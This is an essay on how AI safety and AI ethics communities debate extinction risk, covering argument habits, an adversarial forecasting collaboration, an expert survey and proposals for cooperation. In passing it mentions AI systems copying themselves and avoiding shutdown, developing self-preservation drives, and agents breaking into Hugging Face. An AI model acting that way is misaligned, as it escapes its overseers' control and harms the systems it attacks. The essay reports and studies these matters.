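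Nobody has evidence about extinction from AI that is anywhere near as good as the evidence about HIV, so neither side of the AI debate can justifiably compare the other to the AIDS dissidents. Where the evidence is this thin, a community needs a very good reason to ignore a competent critic. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum make this rule harder to follow than it should be, because both give more powerful votes to people whose past contributions have been popular. Members who already have influence therefore also have the most say over which criticisms everyone else sees.

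### Four habits of argument

Longino's conditions apply to communities. Rationalists and effective altruists have also tried to improve how individuals argue, through habits such as steelmanning, double crux, the ideological Turing test and stating one's confidence.

Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of an opponent's argument, the opposite of attacking a straw man. As an example of failing to do this, Nielsen describes making a claim about a future superintelligence and getting a list of things today's chatbots can't do in reply. He compares this to refuting a claim about rockets by discussing bicycles. A steelman of the chatbot objection might be that current methods have a limit that more computing power won't remove, which would at least address future systems.

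The weakness of steelmanning is that the person doing it decides what counts as strong. An effective altruist might turn Kate Crawford's "white guy problem" into the claim that a dollar spent fixing biased software prevents more suffering than a dollar spent preventing extinction. That claim is respectable, but it leaves out Crawford's question, which was whose problems get noticed. Asking people what they mean is safer. The psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley ran 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective helps us understand them. They found no consistent evidence that it does, but talking to the other person did help.

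Double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit in Berkeley that grew out of the rationalist community. A crux is a belief you couldn't give up without changing your mind about the main question. For example, a campaigner wants to pause AI development because she thinks companies can't tell when a model is deceiving them. An engineer opposes a pause because he thinks they can. If each would switch sides on learning the other was right about this, they have found a double crux, and can stop arguing about pauses and look at how well the tests for deception work.

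Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of double crux, and it doesn't suit some disagreements. For example, if Nielsen is right that people's professional training shapes their views on whether anyone will discover a cheap and simple recipe for catastrophe, neither side can easily explain its view in a conversation, even though the question looks like a good crux. The method also favours people whose beliefs rest on short chains of reasons. A historian whose doubts rest on fifty cases may struggle to name the one that would change her mind, and a rationalist may then wrongly conclude that she isn't arguing in good faith.

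The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011, after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservatives' views but conservatives couldn't explain liberals'. In the test, a person writes as if she held the opposing view, and judges who hold it try to tell her answers from genuine ones. The blogger Leah Libresco ran one that year with Christians and atheists. The test exposes people who only think they understand their opponents. But an outsider who makes the right argument in the wrong vocabulary will fail, and someone who has learned the jargon may pass without understanding much.

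Of the habits that make disagreement informed and open-minded, stating one's confidence has the best evidence behind it. Members of these communities often put a number on a claim, or begin an essay with a note such as "written quickly, about 70% sure". In Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, around an hour of training in probability made people about 10% more accurate. However, the organisers could score those forecasts, and questions in one long-running tournament stayed open for an average of 214 days. Nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction by 2100 for decades.

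Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. *Views on AI aren't binary* mentions that people on several sides have criticised quoting a "p(doom)", one's personal probability of catastrophe, as subjective and unscientific. A lawyer who says that a danger is serious and that she can't put a number on it may be more honest than someone who says 14%, but she will sound evasive to forecasters.

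### Eight weeks of arguing about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested what several of these habits can achieve together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the institute's 2022 tournament left specialists and superforecasters about as far apart as before. Some readers thought the participants hadn't engaged with each other properly. So in April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and much more time, in an adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree design research together to find out why.

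*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk and 11 people worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Most of the worried participants were recommended by effective altruists or by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, each participant had a fortnightly video call with someone from the other side, and the pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for the cruxes of their disagreement. Participants also argued on a private forum. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

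| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
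| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Going by the medians, the two sides moved slightly towards each other, but the sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Six of the worried participants became less worried. For three of them, the sceptics' arguments had little to do with the change, which they said happened because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

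It is tempting to conclude that both sides were stubborn, but a reasonable person can't plan to be persuaded. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how a crux works with a participant who puts catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If it happens her forecast will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't her forecast will rise to 29.7%. On average she ends up where she began:

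$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

Her forecasts have to balance like this, because if she expected to be less worried in 2030, she should already be less worried now. By the same rule, a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give herself more than a one in ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. People show that they are open-minded by saying what would change their estimates, and then changing them when it happens.

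The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a real demonstration would affect them far more than theory did, and the worried group said that several more years without one would reassure them. But for a typical pair, learning the answer would shrink the gap between them only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which is a real demonstration of some, but not all, of what that question asks about. It would be worth asking the same 22 people for new forecasts.

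Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement and found moderate evidence against one of them, that the two sides hadn't understood each other. In a closing survey, each side could list most of the other's best arguments. This test was easier than Caplan's, because nobody had to fool a judge. The lists also had gaps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case left out that group's own first argument, that *survival* requires many things to go right. The worried group's summary had no heading for the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon.

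That second gap matters because timing was a large part of the dispute. The two sides gave fairly similar chances that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, such as halving the population or making most people miserable. But the worried participants expected the harm this century, while the sceptics spread the risk over the whole millennium. Different expectations about events before 2030 explained little of the dispute. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

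The two groups also had deeper differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from how many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary asked whether they trust such arguments in general or only about AI, which would look like special pleading. Another answered that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory, because past experience favours the sceptics. The first replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that it is a bad sign when an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records.

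That last point has some force, but it would have more if the forecasters' records covered questions like this one. The sceptics also did most of the preparation. They had a reading list that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. The report describes no equivalent reading for the worried group. A project like this should give both sides something to read, or the sceptics' continued disagreement will look like a failure to learn the material.

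For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may be sensible, since a forecaster who sees trusted colleagues become alarmed can infer that they have learned something. But if everyone waits for everyone else, good evidence could go years without changing anyone's forecast.

Small changes of belief are normal in this kind of research. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported that someone had, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. The scholars rarely abandoned a theory, but often came away with a better idea of when it holds. The organisers of the institute's project chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, so the project can't show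 how ordinary researchers would respond. But it does show that intelligent people can argue carefully for eighty hours and still put the risk at less than a hundredth of their opponents' estimate.

### Are the sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Many people in AI safety suspect that sceptics would worry more if they knew the field's ideas. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew certain terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about risk. Instrumental convergence, for instance, is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources. Only 21% knew the term fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract says, wrongly, that only 21% had heard of it.)

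People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. One such term is "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

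The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field gave each participant a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This doesn't refute the theory, because people can't learn much from five minutes of reading.

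Asking experts about these terms also tests their vocabulary. About half of the experts agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation, so many of them accepted the main idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing its name. The safety researchers had gaps too, and knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning concepts. Field didn't ask anyone about the vocabulary of AI ethics, and safety researchers might have done badly on that as well.

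Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. Only 87 reached the final part. The published averages imply that there were only seven or eight safety researchers. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to answer, as Field acknowledges.

The survey is more useful for showing that the labels "worried" and "sceptical" describe most experts poorly. Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics held a similar position, since several said that even a 1% risk would be far too high.

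Field's theory also has to account for those sceptics, who spent weeks learning about instrumental convergence and could explain why it matters but hardly changed their forecasts. Unfamiliarity may well explain the scepticism of people who have never read about the subject, but it doesn't explain that of the best-informed sceptics, whom a defender most needs to answer.

### Working across the divide

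In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow and colleagues worry about what political scientists call sorting, where people's opinions on many separate questions line up into two opposing packages. Sorting makes opponents easier to caricature, and it silences anyone whose views don't fit either package. They make five proposals for preventing it between AI safety and AI ethics:

- Governments can give different teams responsibility for different harms, so that the teams don't have to agree on which matters most.
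- Researchers from both fields can campaign together for measures they both want. Their examples include letters asking for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems, and for restrictions on sexual deepfakes.
- Where a dispute is about facts, the two sides can test it, as researchers have done with the claim that the fields compete for attention.
- People can say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. Bristow and colleagues call such a person a "surprising validator". An AI ethics researcher might admit that some new systems really are impressive, and a safety researcher might criticise a colleague for sneering at work on bias.
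- The public can have more say in decisions about AI, so that neither group gets to settle them alone.

The surprising validator is the easiest of these to use and perhaps the most useful. If a well-known AI safety researcher says that a company is using extinction to avoid questions about copyright, listeners can't attribute the criticism to hostility towards AI safety. Before they cooperate, some people in AI ethics want roughly this concession, that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the danger is real. A safety researcher could grant that the companies get some benefit without giving up any of her beliefs about the risk.

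One objection to bridge-building is that the two sides mostly disagree about a fact, rather than misunderstand each other. Häggström quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Compromise can't settle whether the danger is real. Häggström also started his essay expecting to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. If so, asking both sides for equal concessions would be unfair to the side that had made fewer demands.

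Häggström sides mostly with AI safety, and a critic might count the demands for silence differently, since a group with plenty of money and access to ministers doesn't need to tell anybody to be quiet. People can't settle whether the risk is real by being polite, so the proposals work best where they don't need to settle it first. Whittaker and Häggström could both sign a letter asking for legal protection for independent testers, because Whittaker expects the testers to find discrimination and Häggström expects them to find deception. But they couldn't write a research budget together without arguing about whether the risk is real.

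### Rewriting the insults

*Why They Disagree*, a more recent working paper about debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises of AI "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. This is a good way to start on an insult, because an insult usually contains several kinds at once. Take "this is a worry for privileged techbros". Someone who means it seriously could say one of these instead:

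1. *AI safety organisations that depend on the field's largest donor publish higher estimates of extinction risk than organisations that don't.* To check this, list the organisations that government reports on AI cite, look up who funds them, and compare their estimates. If the ones with other sources of money are just as worried, the criticism fails.
2. *AI companies' safety plans overlook failures that people outside the technology industry would spot.* Give the same plan to the usual reviewers and to a panel of nurses, union officials and former factory inspectors. Then ask independent engineers to rate the problems each panel found, without telling them which panel found what. The criticism fails if the second panel adds nothing serious.
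3. *A company can legally release a model that its own staff think might cause a catastrophe, and no public official can stop it beforehand.* A lawyer can check this country by country. Anyone who can name the official and the power has refuted it for that country.

None of these mentions race or sex, and a critic may feel that something is missing. If she means that it is unjust for such a small and fortunate group to make decisions for everyone, she is making a moral claim and should say so directly. No survey will settle it, but people can at least argue about it as a moral claim rather than as a claim about probabilities.

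Defenders have dismissive lines of their own. A common one is that people who work on bias are rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic because they don't understand the arguments. It can be rewritten in the same way:

1. *AI ethics researchers who dismiss extinction can't state the case for it accurately.* An ideological Turing test would check this. Ask twenty of them to write the case for loss of control, mix their answers with twenty from people who believe it, and see whether AI safety researchers can tell which are which. To stop jargon from giving the answer away, an editor should first put all forty into plain English.
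2. *They would become more worried if they studied the arguments properly.* Recruit a group of them, pay half, chosen at random, to spend a month on the best material, and compare the two halves afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's project counts against this claim, though its sceptics were mostly forecasters and it had no comparison group.
3. *Rules against present harms do nothing to prevent loss of control.* Take the rules that AI ethics researchers support, such as compulsory outside audits and public reporting of incidents, and ask security engineers whether any of them would have prevented or shortened the attack on Hugging Face. If even one would have, the claim is false, and some of the deckchairs were lifeboats.
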